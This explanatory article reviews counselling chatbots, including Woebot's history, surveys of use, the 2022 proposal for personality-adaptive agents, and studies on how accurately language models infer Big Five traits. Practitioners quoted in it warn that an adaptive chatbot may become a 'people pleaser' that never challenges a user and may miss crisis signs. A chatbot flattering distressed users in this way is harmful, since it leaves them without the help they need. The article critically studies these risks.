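# Automated counselling and mental-health chatbots: when they should adapt to personality and when a human clinician must take over

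## Automated counselling, personality traits and handover: the background

A counselling chatbot is a program that holds conversations meant to relieve distress or treat a mental-health problem. Several companies have built such programs, but many people instead use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which were not designed for mental-health care. Anyone who designs or runs a chatbot that people use for counselling must decide what, if anything, about the user it should adapt to, and when a human clinician must take over.

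In an invented case, a student writes to a chatbot at one in the morning. She has failed an exam and slept badly for a week, and she says she can't see the point of going on. By default, the program sends a cheerful greeting and a sleep exercise. It could keep the exercise but drop the cheerfulness, because her messages are short and flat. It could instead send an exercise for runaway worry, because she writes like someone who worries a great deal. Or it could alert the counsellor on night duty, because "going on" may refer to living, not just to the course. Misjudging the tone would probably do little harm, but if the program misreads "going on", she could die. It has to make both judgements from the same few lines of text.

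Some designers want the chatbot to go further and estimate the student's personality from her writing. Ahmad, Siemon and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care*. Whether it is feasible or wise depends a good deal on the kind of program that makes the estimate.

### From scripts to language models

ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, imitated a therapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to talk and reflected their own words back to them. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum presented it in 1966 as a demonstration, with no commercial aim. The program searched each message for keywords and assembled a reply from hand-written rules, so a mention of the user's mother might trigger a request to say more about the family. Although ELIZA had no model of the person, Ahmad and colleagues recount that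 people attributed human characteristics to it and that some psychiatrists saw it as a possible form of treatment.

Woebot and Wysa, two phone apps for people with symptoms of anxiety or depression, belong to a later generation. Both draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Wysa also uses other methods, including mindfulness. The early version of Woebot followed a decision tree, a branching script in which each answer leads to the next prepared message. It began a conversation by asking what the user was doing and how they felt, then presented a short video or a word game about common errors of thinking, and finished within about ten minutes. It interpreted free text only at certain points in the tree, to select the next branch. On the first day, it told users that it was closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help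 book" than to a person.

Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, randomly assigned 70 students with self-reported symptoms of depression and anxiety to two weeks of Woebot or to an ebook about depression. The Woebot group finished about 2.5 points lower than the ebook group on a 27-point depression questionnaire but did no better on anxiety. The trial was small and short, and 31% of the ebook group and 9% of the Woebot group missed the final measurement.

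Woebot Health announced by email that it would retire the app on 30 June 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The company's founder, Alison Darcy, a co-author of the 2017 trial, blamed the cost and difficulty of satisfying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, according to Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025). In STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), Darcy added that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it.

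The underlying technology had changed. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text and composes each reply afresh. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a shift from narrow scripts to open-ended conversation. The student in the example can write whatever she likes and receive an answer to it, but developers lose control over exactly what the program says. A psychologist can read every line of a script before any user sees it, which is impossible when the replies are written during the conversation. Developers therefore add guardrails, which limit what the model may discuss and check what it produces. Before Woebot Health closed its app, it tried this approach too. Campellone et al. (2025) tested a version with generative AI and reported initial evidence that, with suitable guardrails,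 the user's experience and relationship with the program held up.

### How many people use chatbots this way

In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. About half used chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). One adult in ten had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support this way (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

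Other surveys give very different numbers, mostly because they cover different people or topics. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported on research in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had sought emotional support, coping advice or similar help from it. Only half of Americans use chatbots, so Pew's 10% of all adults is roughly one chatbot user in five, which accounts for much of the difference. An Elon University poll covered by Newsday put the figure at 27% of Americans, but it counted "personal, emotional or social queries", which might include asking how to word a birthday message.

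At the low end, 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary-school students surveyed in England reported using chatbots for mental-health support (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*). Nearly all of these students were also getting help from friends, family or professional services, yet around two-thirds still wanted more. The survey's narrow wording probably accounts for some of the difference from higher estimates, because a teenager who complains to ChatGPT about a friend may well not think of it as mental-health support.

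For handover, who the users are matters more than their overall share. In the research that Gawel reported, almost half of the generative-AI users with severe psychological distress had turned to it for help. Clinicians also see some of these people. Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026) describes an American Psychological Association survey of 1,242 psychologists in April 2026. Three in four had heard from patients about their use of AI, and 97% believed that chatbots could inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours. The 97% figure measures professional worry, not how often the harm occurs.

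### The Big Five

Proposals to adapt a chatbot to personality nearly always rely on the Big Five, the standard description of personality by five traits. Each trait is a scale on which a person can stand anywhere from low to high, so the model does not sort people into types. Someone who scores high on each of the traits might behave as follows:

- openness: seeks out unfamiliar music, ideas or places;
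- conscientiousness: draws up a revision timetable and keeps to it;
- extraversion: talks a lot, loudly and with few pauses;
- agreeableness: pays compliments and seldom attacks the other person in an argument;
- neuroticism: lies awake over a small mistake at work.

The model came out of the study of language. Psychologists reasoned that speakers eventually coin words for any difference between people that matters socially, so they looked for the main dimensions of personality in that vocabulary. How people talk and write also varies somewhat with their traits. Ahmad and colleagues cite work in which extraverts used less formal language and agreeable people expressed more empathy. Designers can use software to look for such patterns in a user's messages and estimate the user's traits. This estimate is called an inferred personality. The older method is a questionnaire, in which people knowingly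 rate statements about themselves.

Personality traits stay fairly stable over years, whereas a mood, such as the student's despair at one in the morning, may lift by the weekend. The two are easy to confuse in text. Neuroticism is the hardest trait to tell from a mood, because a person having a bad week, as many users of counselling chatbots are, may write much as a habitual worrier does.

### What a chatbot can change, and who chooses

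Style adaptation changes tone, length, formality or warmth, but not the advice. Woebot did this modestly, answering a report of loneliness with sympathy and good news with a cheer. Content tailoring changes the exercises, the advice or the treatment itself. Woebot also did some of this, helping a user who reported feeling anxious with the event that was causing the anxiety. Both kinds of adaptation responded to the mood the user had just reported. The tree had the same structure for everyone, and nothing in it depended on personality, which is why Ahmad and colleagues class Woebot and Wysa as "one-size-fits-all" despite the tailoring.

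Adapting a chatbot's tone carries different risks from adapting the help it offers. A program that misjudges how much warmth someone likes may irritate them until they stop using it, whereas one that withholds a useful exercise because of a mistaken trait estimate may leave them unaware that the exercise exists. People do act on chatbots' advice. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a large trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a language model's advice after a single 20-minute session, with no measurable benefit to their well-being two to three weeks later. In practice, tone and advice overlap, because telling someone more gently to see a doctor can make the advice itself less clear.

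User-set customisation differs from both because the user explicitly asks for the change, whether of style or content, and can reverse it. ChatGPT users already do this, and some put considerable effort into inventing personas for it and rewording their instructions until the replies suit them. A system that adapts unasked may produce exactly the same sentence, but the user does not know that it is based on an estimate of their character, so they would not think to correct that estimate.

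Much research uses the word "personalisation" for all of these things. Amat-Lefort and colleagues define it as tailoring responses to a person's needs, preferences and interaction history, which covers style, content and the user's own settings. In their survey of 1,343 people in seven countries who used language models for emotional support, those who found the system more personalised also tended to trust it more. The researchers measured everything at one point in time, so the result cannot show whether personalisation produced the trust, and greater trust does not necessarily mean that users got better.

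### Degrees of human involvement

At one extreme, the chatbot answers whatever the user writes, and no one else reads the conversation or is told about it.

With signposting, the program also displays a helpline number or advises the user to seek help, but it contacts nobody on the user's behalf. In the 2017 trial, Woebot automatically gave helpline numbers to participants who reported suicidal thoughts, self-harm or long-standing depression. Such triggers can misfire. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, described a Woebot user with obsessive-compulsive disorder who typed the word "suicide" because she feared that she might one day think of killing herself. The program treated her as if she were in immediate danger and sent crisis resources, which she thought could have made matters worse had she not already been through therapy. Darcy replied that Woebot was not intended for people with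 that disorder and was not a crisis service.

In a live transfer, a person joins or takes over the conversation while the user is still there, as the counsellor on night duty does in the example. This is a handover in the full sense, the transfer of a conversation or of someone's care from a chatbot to a human. It works only if someone is on duty. The operator also has to make the trigger sensitive enough to avoid missing people, but not so sensitive that false alarms overwhelm the staff.

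A clinician may also monitor conversations without taking part in them. The value of this depends heavily on timing, because a reviewer who reads a transcript days later can improve the program but cannot help someone who was in danger at the time. Woebot told its trial participants that a psychologist was "keeping an eye on things", but not in real time, and urged them to call 911 in an emergency. In the trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, a human monitored every interaction and intervened when a reply was harmful or not evidence-based, according to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*.

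At the other extreme, a clinician leads the treatment and the chatbot is an aid, for example to record moods or practise exercises between appointments. Handover is not normally necessary, because the clinician remains responsible throughout. CEBC's *Woebot for Adolescents* describes an app of roughly this kind, which its maker intended for use alongside clinical care. However, a teenager can open such an app with no clinician involved.

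Joe Braidwood, who co-founded the counselling chatbot Yara AI, came to doubt that chatbots should be used with people in crisis. On closing the service, he wrote that when such a person reaches out, "AI becomes dangerous. Not just inadequate. Dangerous" (quoted in *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down*, Behavioral Health Business, 2025). This is one founder's judgement rather than a measurement, but he had a commercial reason to conclude the opposite.

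### Four terms from the studies

A randomised trial assigns participants by chance to the treatment or to something else, so later differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect differences that existed at the start. A waitlist control is a comparison group that receives the treatment only after the study ends, so the trial compares the treatment with waiting rather than with another form of help.

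A correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. It ranges from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they rise in step). Its square gives the share of variation that the two have in common, so quantities with an r of 0.3 share only 9% of their variation.

A standardised difference, d, is the gap between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the Woebot trial, d for depression was 0.44. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average Woebot user ended with milder symptoms than about two-thirds of the people who had received the ebook.

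## The 2022 proposal for a counselling chatbot that adapts to personality

Ahmad and colleagues wanted a counselling chatbot to estimate each user's Big Five traits from their messages and adjust its own personality to suit. A chatbot's "personality" here means how it comes across through its wording and manner, for example as outgoing or reserved. They called such a chatbot a "personality-adaptive conversational agent", a name that members of the group had already used in Ahmad, Siemon and colleagues (2020), *Introducing "Raffi"*, for a prototype meant to talk with customers. The 2022 paper applied the idea to mental-health care and set out principles for developers. It is a design study that presents a plan and some opinions about it, but no trial of a working chatbot.

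### The two premises

The proposal starts from the observation that people treat computers as social actors. When a program writes in ordinary language, or has a name and a face, people respond to it much as they would to a person and attribute a personality to it. In experiments from the 1990s that Ahmad and colleagues cite, participants judged whether a computer was extraverted or introverted by how forcefully it expressed itself, how confident it sounded and whether it spoke first.

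The proposal also assumes that personality traits show in people's word use, and that more extreme traits show more consistently. How accurately software can infer an individual's traits is a separate question, which researchers have tested on 555 interviews.

If both premises hold, a chatbot can form an impression of the user and convey a personality of its own, but neither premise determines which chatbot suits which user. To match them, the group's earlier work relied on psychology's "law of attraction", the idea that people prefer company, and perhaps machines, with a personality like their own. The 2022 paper instead relies on a comparison with psychotherapy, arguing that chatbots should learn to adapt to their users because good therapists adapt to their patients and existing chatbots do not.

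### Sixty respondents, six practitioners and six principles

In December 2020 the researchers gave an open-ended questionnaire to 60 people recruited through their own contacts and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. The respondents read an explanation of the idea and watched a video of a scripted chat, which lasted just over two minutes. In the chat, a user called Jules tells the chatbot, Raffi, that anxiety and negative thoughts have come back. Raffi recalls their earlier conversations, offers encouragement and suggests a meditation app. The respondents then described the chatbot they would want for themselves.

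Many of their wishes were compatible: the chatbot should be available at any hour, remember past conversations and keep their data safe. They disagreed about its manner, including its use of emojis. Some wanted a witty friend who wrote informally, while others wanted a formal and rather firm virtual therapist, or a quiet companion with a soothing voice.

The researchers condensed the answers into 28 wishes, combined these with problems they had found in the literature, and drafted six principles. In March and April 2021 they discussed the draft with a psychologist, four psychiatrists and a social worker who had trained as a therapist, and then revised it. In plain terms, the final principles are:

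1. **Proactive support.** The chatbot is available around the clock and checks in on the user at agreed intervals.
2. **Competence.** It has specialist knowledge and uses therapeutic techniques.
3. **Transparency.** It is open with the user about safety and privacy.
4. **Social role.** The user chooses a role for it, such as friend or therapist, and it can switch roles where that would help the therapy.
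5. **Anthropomorphism.** The user decides how human it should seem, by choosing between text, a voice and an animated figure.
6. **Personality adaptivity.** It uses wording typical of particular traits, so that it can adapt to the personality the user prefers.

Users set much of this customisation themselves. They choose the chatbot's role and how human it seems, and could just as easily select a preferred personality in a settings menu. The software architecture introduces the estimate of the user's own traits.

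### From a message to an adapted reply

The user types a message in an app such as WhatsApp or on a website. The bot service interprets the message, while a "personality mining" service estimates the user's traits from what they have written. The central application combines this estimate with a database of therapeutic methods and past conversations to set the chatbot's role, style and degree of human likeness, and the bot service replies accordingly. A conversation designer writes the patterns for these replies beforehand, ideally with a therapist.

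Ahmad and colleagues describe two techniques for estimating personality traits. The older one counts how often a person uses words from categories that psychologists have defined. The newer one uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. The software can then relate words to one another without a psychologist sorting them first.

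The researchers named IBM's Personality Insights as a ready-made service. IBM had decided to withdraw it by November 2020, according to a company reply to Jones in *Watson PI Deprecated*, a thread on IBM's user forum. The service closed in 2021, before the paper came out. The closure did less damage to the proposal than it might have, because the researchers had designed the architecture so that developers could substitute other technology.

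*The hidden layer of personalization in AI agents* (Ahmad, 2026) explains how the Raffi prototype used the same IBM service. The program stored the user's messages until they reached the 100-word minimum that IBM required for analysis. The service then returned a percentile for each trait, so a score of 83 for extraversion meant "more extraverted than 83% of the comparison population". Raffi used these scores to choose between conversation paths that the designers had written in advance. Ahmad, who now works for the customer-service software company Parloa, thinks a single well-prompted language model could in principle replace this whole system. People would still have to decide which style fits which user, and when to change it.

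The IBM service's 100-word minimum can be hard to meet in counselling. The student who writes at one in the morning sends only a few lines, probably too few to score. A language model can respond to the tone of a very short message, but that tone may reflect her mood rather than a personality trait.

### What the practitioners objected to

All six practitioners liked the central idea. They considered the ability to grasp a patient's personality the most valuable feature such a chatbot could have, and one psychiatrist remarked that therapists themselves behave somewhat like a personality-adaptive agent. The practitioners' reservations were mostly about what the chatbot would do after adapting.

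Two psychiatrists did not want the chatbot to be agreeable all the time. One said that it should be able to adopt a "provocative style" to "break the patient through their reserve from time to time". The other warned that it must not become a "people pleaser". Two of the practitioners also doubted that a chatbot that acts as a permanent friend, never contradicting the user or raising unpleasant topics, would always help therapy. For example, a user who avoids every gathering may prefer a chatbot that sympathises with how tiring people are. A chatbot that adapts to this preference may be pleasant company, but it will not question the avoidance.

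The researchers dealt with part of this objection by allowing the chatbot to change roles for the sake of the therapy. In the principle on personality, they only replaced the user's "preferred communication style" with "preferred personality". Under that wording, the chatbot would still avoid criticising anyone who prefers not to be criticised.

The practitioners also had concerns about proactive messages. They saw the value of regular check-ins for people with depression or an anxiety disorder, who often cannot bring themselves to seek help. But one psychiatrist thought that unprompted messages might make patients with schizophrenia or paranoia feel watched. Two others wanted the patient or the treating therapist to set the intervals, so the researchers added that check-ins should be "mutually agreed". This helps only if the right people are asked. Paranoia is a symptom, not a Big Five trait,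 so a personality estimate would not show that a patient should be left alone. The chatbot would need access to the diagnosis or to a clinician who knows it.

One psychiatrist feared that a very human-like chatbot could make patients dependent on it. Another practitioner argued that some patients need to sense a social presence before they can open up. Both may be right about different patients. This is a problem for a principle that lets users choose, because the person most at risk of dependence may well choose the most human-like version. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a relationship with a chatbot can be easier than one with a person, and that users may lose interest in friends and family.

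Four of the six were also sceptical that a chatbot could reproduce the richness of a conversation with a human therapist, and two of the psychiatrists stressed the need to notice warning signs that patients don't state directly. Overall, the psychiatrists judged that such a chatbot alone could not help people with severe mental illness, but they could imagine it as a tool for a patient and their current therapist.

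The researchers recruited only six clinicians, all from their personal network. None was older than 38 or had ten years' experience, and they judged only a description of the chatbot. One psychiatrist said he would have to try such a chatbot to see how it really worked. The clinicians' approval is therefore weak evidence that it would help anyone. These limitations matter less for their objections, because each identifies a specific way adaptation could go wrong, and a developer can check for it regardless of how many clinicians raised it.

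### Users asked for a human too

The 60 respondents' wishes included a chatbot that would notice warning signals, could refer the user to a human therapist, and would let the user's therapist monitor it. Respondents also said they did not want to become dependent on it or withdraw from other people.

*Requirements and Solution Approaches to Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents in Mental Health Care* (Siemon et al., 2022) gives more detail on what appear to be the same 60 people. Most respondents suggested that human therapists monitor the chatbot, and one pointed out that "even human therapists in training have mandatory supervision". Others feared that the chatbot would misunderstand them and make their negative thoughts worse, or that it would be unable to handle a severe case. Respondents also saw advantages in a chatbot that might help someone cope until a therapist was free and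 would not get annoyed when the same topic came up again.

Siemon and colleagues used these answers to make several recommendations about human care. A therapist might read the patient's conversations with the chatbot or go through them in a session, and the chatbot should help people find proper treatment. Companies should advertise it as a first point of contact or an accompaniment to therapy, never as a substitute. They also suggested that an initial personality test could help reveal illness beyond the chatbot's abilities. That seems optimistic, because a Big Five questionnaire measures ordinary differences between people. Screening for severe illness would need questions designed for that purpose.

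In their 2022 design, Ahmad and colleagues required the chatbot to recognise critical words, such as those expressing suicidal thoughts, and involve a human therapist. But the principle they derived from this requirement, transparency, covers only how the chatbot communicates about safety and privacy, and their account of the architecture includes no component that alerts anyone. A developer could follow all six principles and still build a chatbot that never hands a user over. Later in the paper, the researchers call monitoring by professionals "crucial" for people with more severe problems, but they do not specify who would read the conversations, how soon, or what they would do next.

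### Choosing a manner or having one inferred

The respondents wanted different things from a chatbot, which is a good reason to let people choose its style but not yet a reason to infer their traits. None of them had experienced a chatbot that adapted, because they all watched the same video, in which Raffi was extraverted and agreeable. Inferring traits would work better than letting people choose from a menu only if the software estimated traits accurately and those traits predicted which style a person wants.

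The group had already tested the second condition in *Communicating with Machines* (Ahmad, Siemon and Robra-Bissantz, 2021). They measured the extraversion of 263 people with a 120-item questionnaire. People who score in the middle are called ambiverts. Each person then watched two videos in which a chatbot made small talk with a fictional user about things like travel and books. The extraverted chatbot in one video wrote short, informal, enthusiastic messages, and the introverted chatbot in the other wrote longer sentences with a richer vocabulary. After each video, the participants put themselves in the user's place and rated their satisfaction with the conversation from 1 to 7.

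| Participants | Number | Extraverted chatbot | Introverted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 58 | 5.40 | 5.30 |
| Ambiverts | 114 | 5.03 | 4.84 |
| Extraverts | 91 | 5.42 | 5.20 |

Introverts rated the extraverted chatbot slightly higher on average, whereas they should have rated the introverted one higher if people preferred a chatbot like themselves. The difference was not statistically significant within any of the three groups. Across all participants, the extraverted chatbot scored slightly higher, 5.25 against 5.08, and this difference just passed the usual threshold for significance.

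Some extraverts clearly preferred the introverted chatbot, and some introverts clearly preferred the extraverted one. The researchers took this as an argument for chatbots that adapt to the user's personality, but it fits the opposite conclusion better. If introverts differ this much among themselves, knowing that someone is an introvert does not settle which chatbot to give them, though asking them might. The experiment therefore does not support the proposal, but it cannot rule out a benefit from matching in real counselling, since the participants only watched other people's small talk.

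An even smaller test had a similar result. According to Ahmad, three people tried one version of Raffi that matched their inferred personality and one that inverted it. Two preferred the match and the third preferred the inversion. In the same article, Ahmad writes that users in an earlier experiment were consistently more satisfied when the chatbot's style matched their own, citing Ahmad, Siemon and Robra-Bissantz (2020), *ExtraBot vs IntroBot*. According to that paper's abstract, however, users were more satisfied with the extraverted chatbot than with the introverted one. Such a general preference would be a reason to make the chatbot extraverted for everyone, which requires no personality estimate.

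A person's preference may change from one conversation to the next. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), users adjusted a chatbot's personality themselves, and their expectations varied with the context and the role they wanted it to play.

Matching also makes little sense for some traits. A chatbot that matched a user high in neuroticism would have to sound worried too, but Ahmad, Siemon and colleagues (2022) note in *A Framework of Personality Cues for Conversational Agents* that mental-health care calls for an empathetic and agreeable chatbot rather than a neurotic one. For this trait at least, a designer needs another rule, such as answering worry with calm, and evidence that it works.

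The same review shows that researchers have studied the five traits unevenly. It collected 148 cues from 22 publications. These are pauses, gestures, turns of phrase and other features that make a chatbot or animated character seem to have a given trait. More than 90 of the cues concern extraversion or introversion. Only six concern openness, and all six are movements or qualities of speech, which a text-only chatbot cannot use. Findings on a few cues conflict. For example, filler words made a character seem more conscientious in one study and less so in another.

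Inferring personality from users' data also raises privacy concerns. Ahmad, Siemon and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Caveats of Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents in Mental Health Care*, had already found that potential users worried about trust and privacy. In the answers that Siemon and colleagues analysed, one person reported feeling "a little bit under a microscope", and another proposed a personality test instead of access to social media accounts. Siemon and colleagues adopted this idea and recommended that users decide which data to share. Many respondents were willing to share data under strict conditions if this made the chatbot more helpful, so it is important to establish whether sharing data does this.

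The 2022 paper could not establish that personalised conversation would improve health, because nobody received treatment. Sixty people, most of whom had no experience of mental-health problems or therapy, watched a video, and six practitioners listened to an explanation. Ahmad and colleagues support the claim by citing a 2014 article of recommendations on the ethics and design of artificial care providers. Later work has not necessarily been tested with patients either. *Personality-Adaptive Conversational AI for Emotional Support* (2026), for example, describes a language-model system that estimates the Big Five at every turn and was tested in 20 simulated dialogues.

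The practitioners pointed out that users do not always choose the manner that would help them, especially when they are unwell, which is a reason not to leave everything to their choice. But a trait estimate does not solve this, since an introvert may need encouragement one week and contradiction the next. To find out whether inferring the manner adds anything, researchers would have to randomly assign people in distress to a chatbot with one fixed manner, one whose manner they choose, or one that infers it, and then compare their symptoms as well as their satisfaction.

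## Inferring personality from conversation: a test on 555 interviews

A chatbot that adapts to a user's personality must first estimate that personality correctly. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested how well language models do this, using interviews in which 555 US adults talked about their own lives. The participants had joined studies of how people adjust to difficult or changing circumstances, such as illness or stress at work. Interviewers followed a script, asking about daily activities, a recent difficult experience, ways of coping, and one bad and one good event. One firefighter described a slow morning with two sons, a first big fire as a new lieutenant, and the first baby the crew delivered.

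The transcripts averaged about 3,000 words. In the same session, participants rated themselves on the BFI-10, a questionnaire with two items for each of the Big Five traits. The researchers compared the models' estimates with these ratings for the 518 people who had complete scores.

### Three models and two tasks

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 and a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1. Stronger models were already available in 2025, so newer ones may do better. In one task, the model predicted from a transcript how the person had answered each of the ten items. In the other, it estimated the five traits directly, on a scale from 1 to 5.

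For the second task, the researchers also compared a "zero-shot" prompt, which contains no worked examples, with a "chain-of-thought" prompt, which includes an instruction to reason in steps before answering. The chain-of-thought prompt did not make the estimates more accurate. But the two prompts, as printed, are nearly identical and both include instructions to reason step by step, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

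### Weak correlations and consistent mistakes

GPT-4.1 Mini's estimates of conscientiousness had the strongest correlation with people's own scores, at 0.25. No model exceeded 0.15 for openness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. Llama's estimates of extraversion and neuroticism correlated weakly and negatively with people's own scores, at −0.10. GPT-4.1 Mini's best result on a single item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". People sometimes say outright that they put things off, but they seldom say that they are reserved.

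Zhu and colleagues also sorted the scores into low, moderate and high. The best model put 42% of people in the right category for openness, 37% for neuroticism, 30% for extraversion, 22% for agreeableness and 21% for conscientiousness. Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that occur by luck, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it never rose above 0.06. Conscientiousness had the best correlation, with the models ranking people slightly better than chance. It had the fewest correct matches because the models rated far too many people as highly conscientious.

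A model run three times on the same 50 people gave almost the same trait scores each time. A developer could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy, but running a wrong estimate again would not reveal the error.

With only the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With the first 1,000 words, they reached 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness. The full transcript did not improve the correlations further, but it put more people in the right category for openness and neuroticism. The interviews opened with daily activities, so the shortest excerpts probably contained little about feelings or relationships, and topic may explain some of the difference. The result is still relevant to the 2022 proposal, whose prototype could score a user after 100 words.

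### What a ten-item questionnaire can validate

Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues developed the BFI-10, which takes about a minute, for research with very little time for assessment (*A Short Scale for Assessing the Big Five Dimensions of Personality*, 2013). *Teacher Personality Predicts Emotional Well-Being and Academic Achievement* cites correlations of 0.74 to 0.89 between the BFI-10 and the 44-item questionnaire its ten items come from. The shared items inflate these figures somewhat, but the short version is good enough to check whether a model ranks several hundred people in roughly the right order.

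The questionnaire is much less suitable for checking an estimate of one person. It has two items per trait, so changing one answer by two points moves the trait score by one point on a five-point scale. The two neuroticism items ask whether someone handles stress well and whether they get nervous easily. Neither mentions sadness, so the questionnaire cannot show whether a model distinguishes someone who worries from someone who is sad.

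Errors in a questionnaire also limit how well any estimate can correlate with it. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which is how consistently it measures on a scale from 0 to 1. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* cites a validation with 60,000 people in which the BFI-10's internal consistency, one measure of reliability, was only 0.44. Even with that low value, the correction raises the best correlation only from 0.25 to 0.25/√0.44, or about 0.38, and a correlation of 0.15 to about 0.23. The short questionnaire therefore explains some of the poor result, but probably not most of it.

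### Why other studies found more, or less

A chatbot infers personality more accurately when it asks about it. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 people exchange 15 messages each with a chatbot based on GPT-4, then complete a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. When the researchers told the chatbot to draw out the user's traits, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.44 with the questionnaire. The average was 0.22 when they told it to get acquainted with the user, and 0.12 when it was simply a helpful assistant. It made little difference whether the researchers had asked the users to converse naturally or to use the chatbot however they liked.

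The interviews resembled the getting-acquainted condition because people talked about themselves without being asked questions designed to reveal their traits. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that targeted specific traits in 20 short conversations with each participant, four per trait. One conversation on neuroticism opened by asking about a recent mistake and how the person had handled it. The resulting trait scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire, from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion.

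However, only 33 people completed that study, so the observed correlation of 0.44 for neuroticism, for example, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Participants rated the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's as equally accurate, about 4 out of 5 for each trait. Since the two profiles agreed only moderately, many people must have accepted at least one score that was fairly inaccurate. Users may therefore miss mistakes even when they are shown their inferred traits.

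The instructions given to a model also affect how accurately it infers personality, even when the text and questionnaire stay the same. *Predicting the Big Five Personality Traits in Chinese Counselling Dialogues* (Yan, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used 853 real sessions from 82 clients who had completed a 60-item questionnaire before their first session. When the researchers asked Qwen, a large Chinese model, to rate the traits directly, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.17 with the clients' questionnaire scores. The correlation rose to 0.43 when they told the model to play the client and answer the questionnaire's items. But asking about items is not enough by itself, since Zhu and colleagues also did this and got weak results.

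Yan and colleagues then trained a smaller model on some of the sessions and reached an average of 0.58. They describe splitting the data by session, and each client had about ten sessions. If the same client's sessions were in both the training and test data, the model could have learned to recognise that client rather than to judge an unfamiliar person. The 0.58 may therefore overstate how well the model would perform with a new user.

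Longer conversations did not reliably improve accuracy in these studies. Yan and colleagues found that accuracy improved only slowly after the first 30% of a session, and *Rethinking Personality Assessment from Human-Agent Dialogues* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer rounds of conversation usually gave better estimates. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that longer chat histories did improve accuracy in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026), a study of models trained on the ChatGPT logs of 668 people. The best result was 61% correct, with three possible categories. Longer histories may help because they cover many days and subjects, whereas a longer conversation mostly adds more from the same day.

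Zhang and colleagues also found that chatbots with different personalities brought out different sides of the users. This complicates adaptation. If a chatbot rates a user as extraverted and becomes livelier, the user may reply in a livelier way, which would seem to confirm the rating.

### How often a user would get the wrong manner

Suppose a chatbot has a lively manner for the more extraverted half of its users and a quiet one for the rest. Suppose also that estimated and true extraversion are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and a scatter plot of the two forms an oval cloud. If their correlation is r, the estimate puts a person in the correct half with probability

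1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula comes from geometry. The estimate is a mixture of the true trait and unrelated noise. If we plot the trait on one axis and the noise on the other, people scatter evenly in every direction around the centre. One line through the centre separates high from low traits, and another, at an angle of arccos(r) to the first, separates high from low estimates. The chatbot misjudges the people in the two wedges between these lines, which together take up arccos(r)/π of the circle.

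At r = 0.3, the angle is about 73 degrees, so the chatbot would choose the right manner for roughly 60% of people. Among 1,000 users, about 400 would get the wrong manner, compared with 500 by coin toss. At r = 0.78, it would choose correctly for 78%. None of these studies came close to that with real people, and recovering a profile that researchers wrote into a simulated help-seeker is easier than inferring a real person's.

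| What the model worked from | Correlation | In the correct half |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 chat, helpful assistant | 0.12 | 54% |
| Chinese counselling, direct prompt | 0.17 | 56% |
| GPT-4 chat, getting acquainted | 0.22 | 57% |
| US interviews, best trait | 0.25 | 58% |
| Chinese counselling, playing the client | 0.43 | 64% |
| GPT-4 chat, probing for traits | 0.44 | 65% |
| Twenty guided chats, 33 people | 0.46 | 65% |
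| Chinese counselling, specially trained model | 0.58 | 70% |

The correlations are averages across the five traits, except for the figure for the US interviews. The percentages assume the bell curves described above.

Many of these mistakes would be trivial because they involve people near the middle, who might be suited to either manner. But the estimate also misclassifies people with pronounced traits. At r = 0.3, someone more extraverted than 93% of the population would still have about a 32% chance of being placed in the introverted half, compared with 3% at r = 0.78. By the same calculation, a chatbot that adapted only when its estimate was that extreme would still put about a third of those users in the wrong half at r = 0.3.

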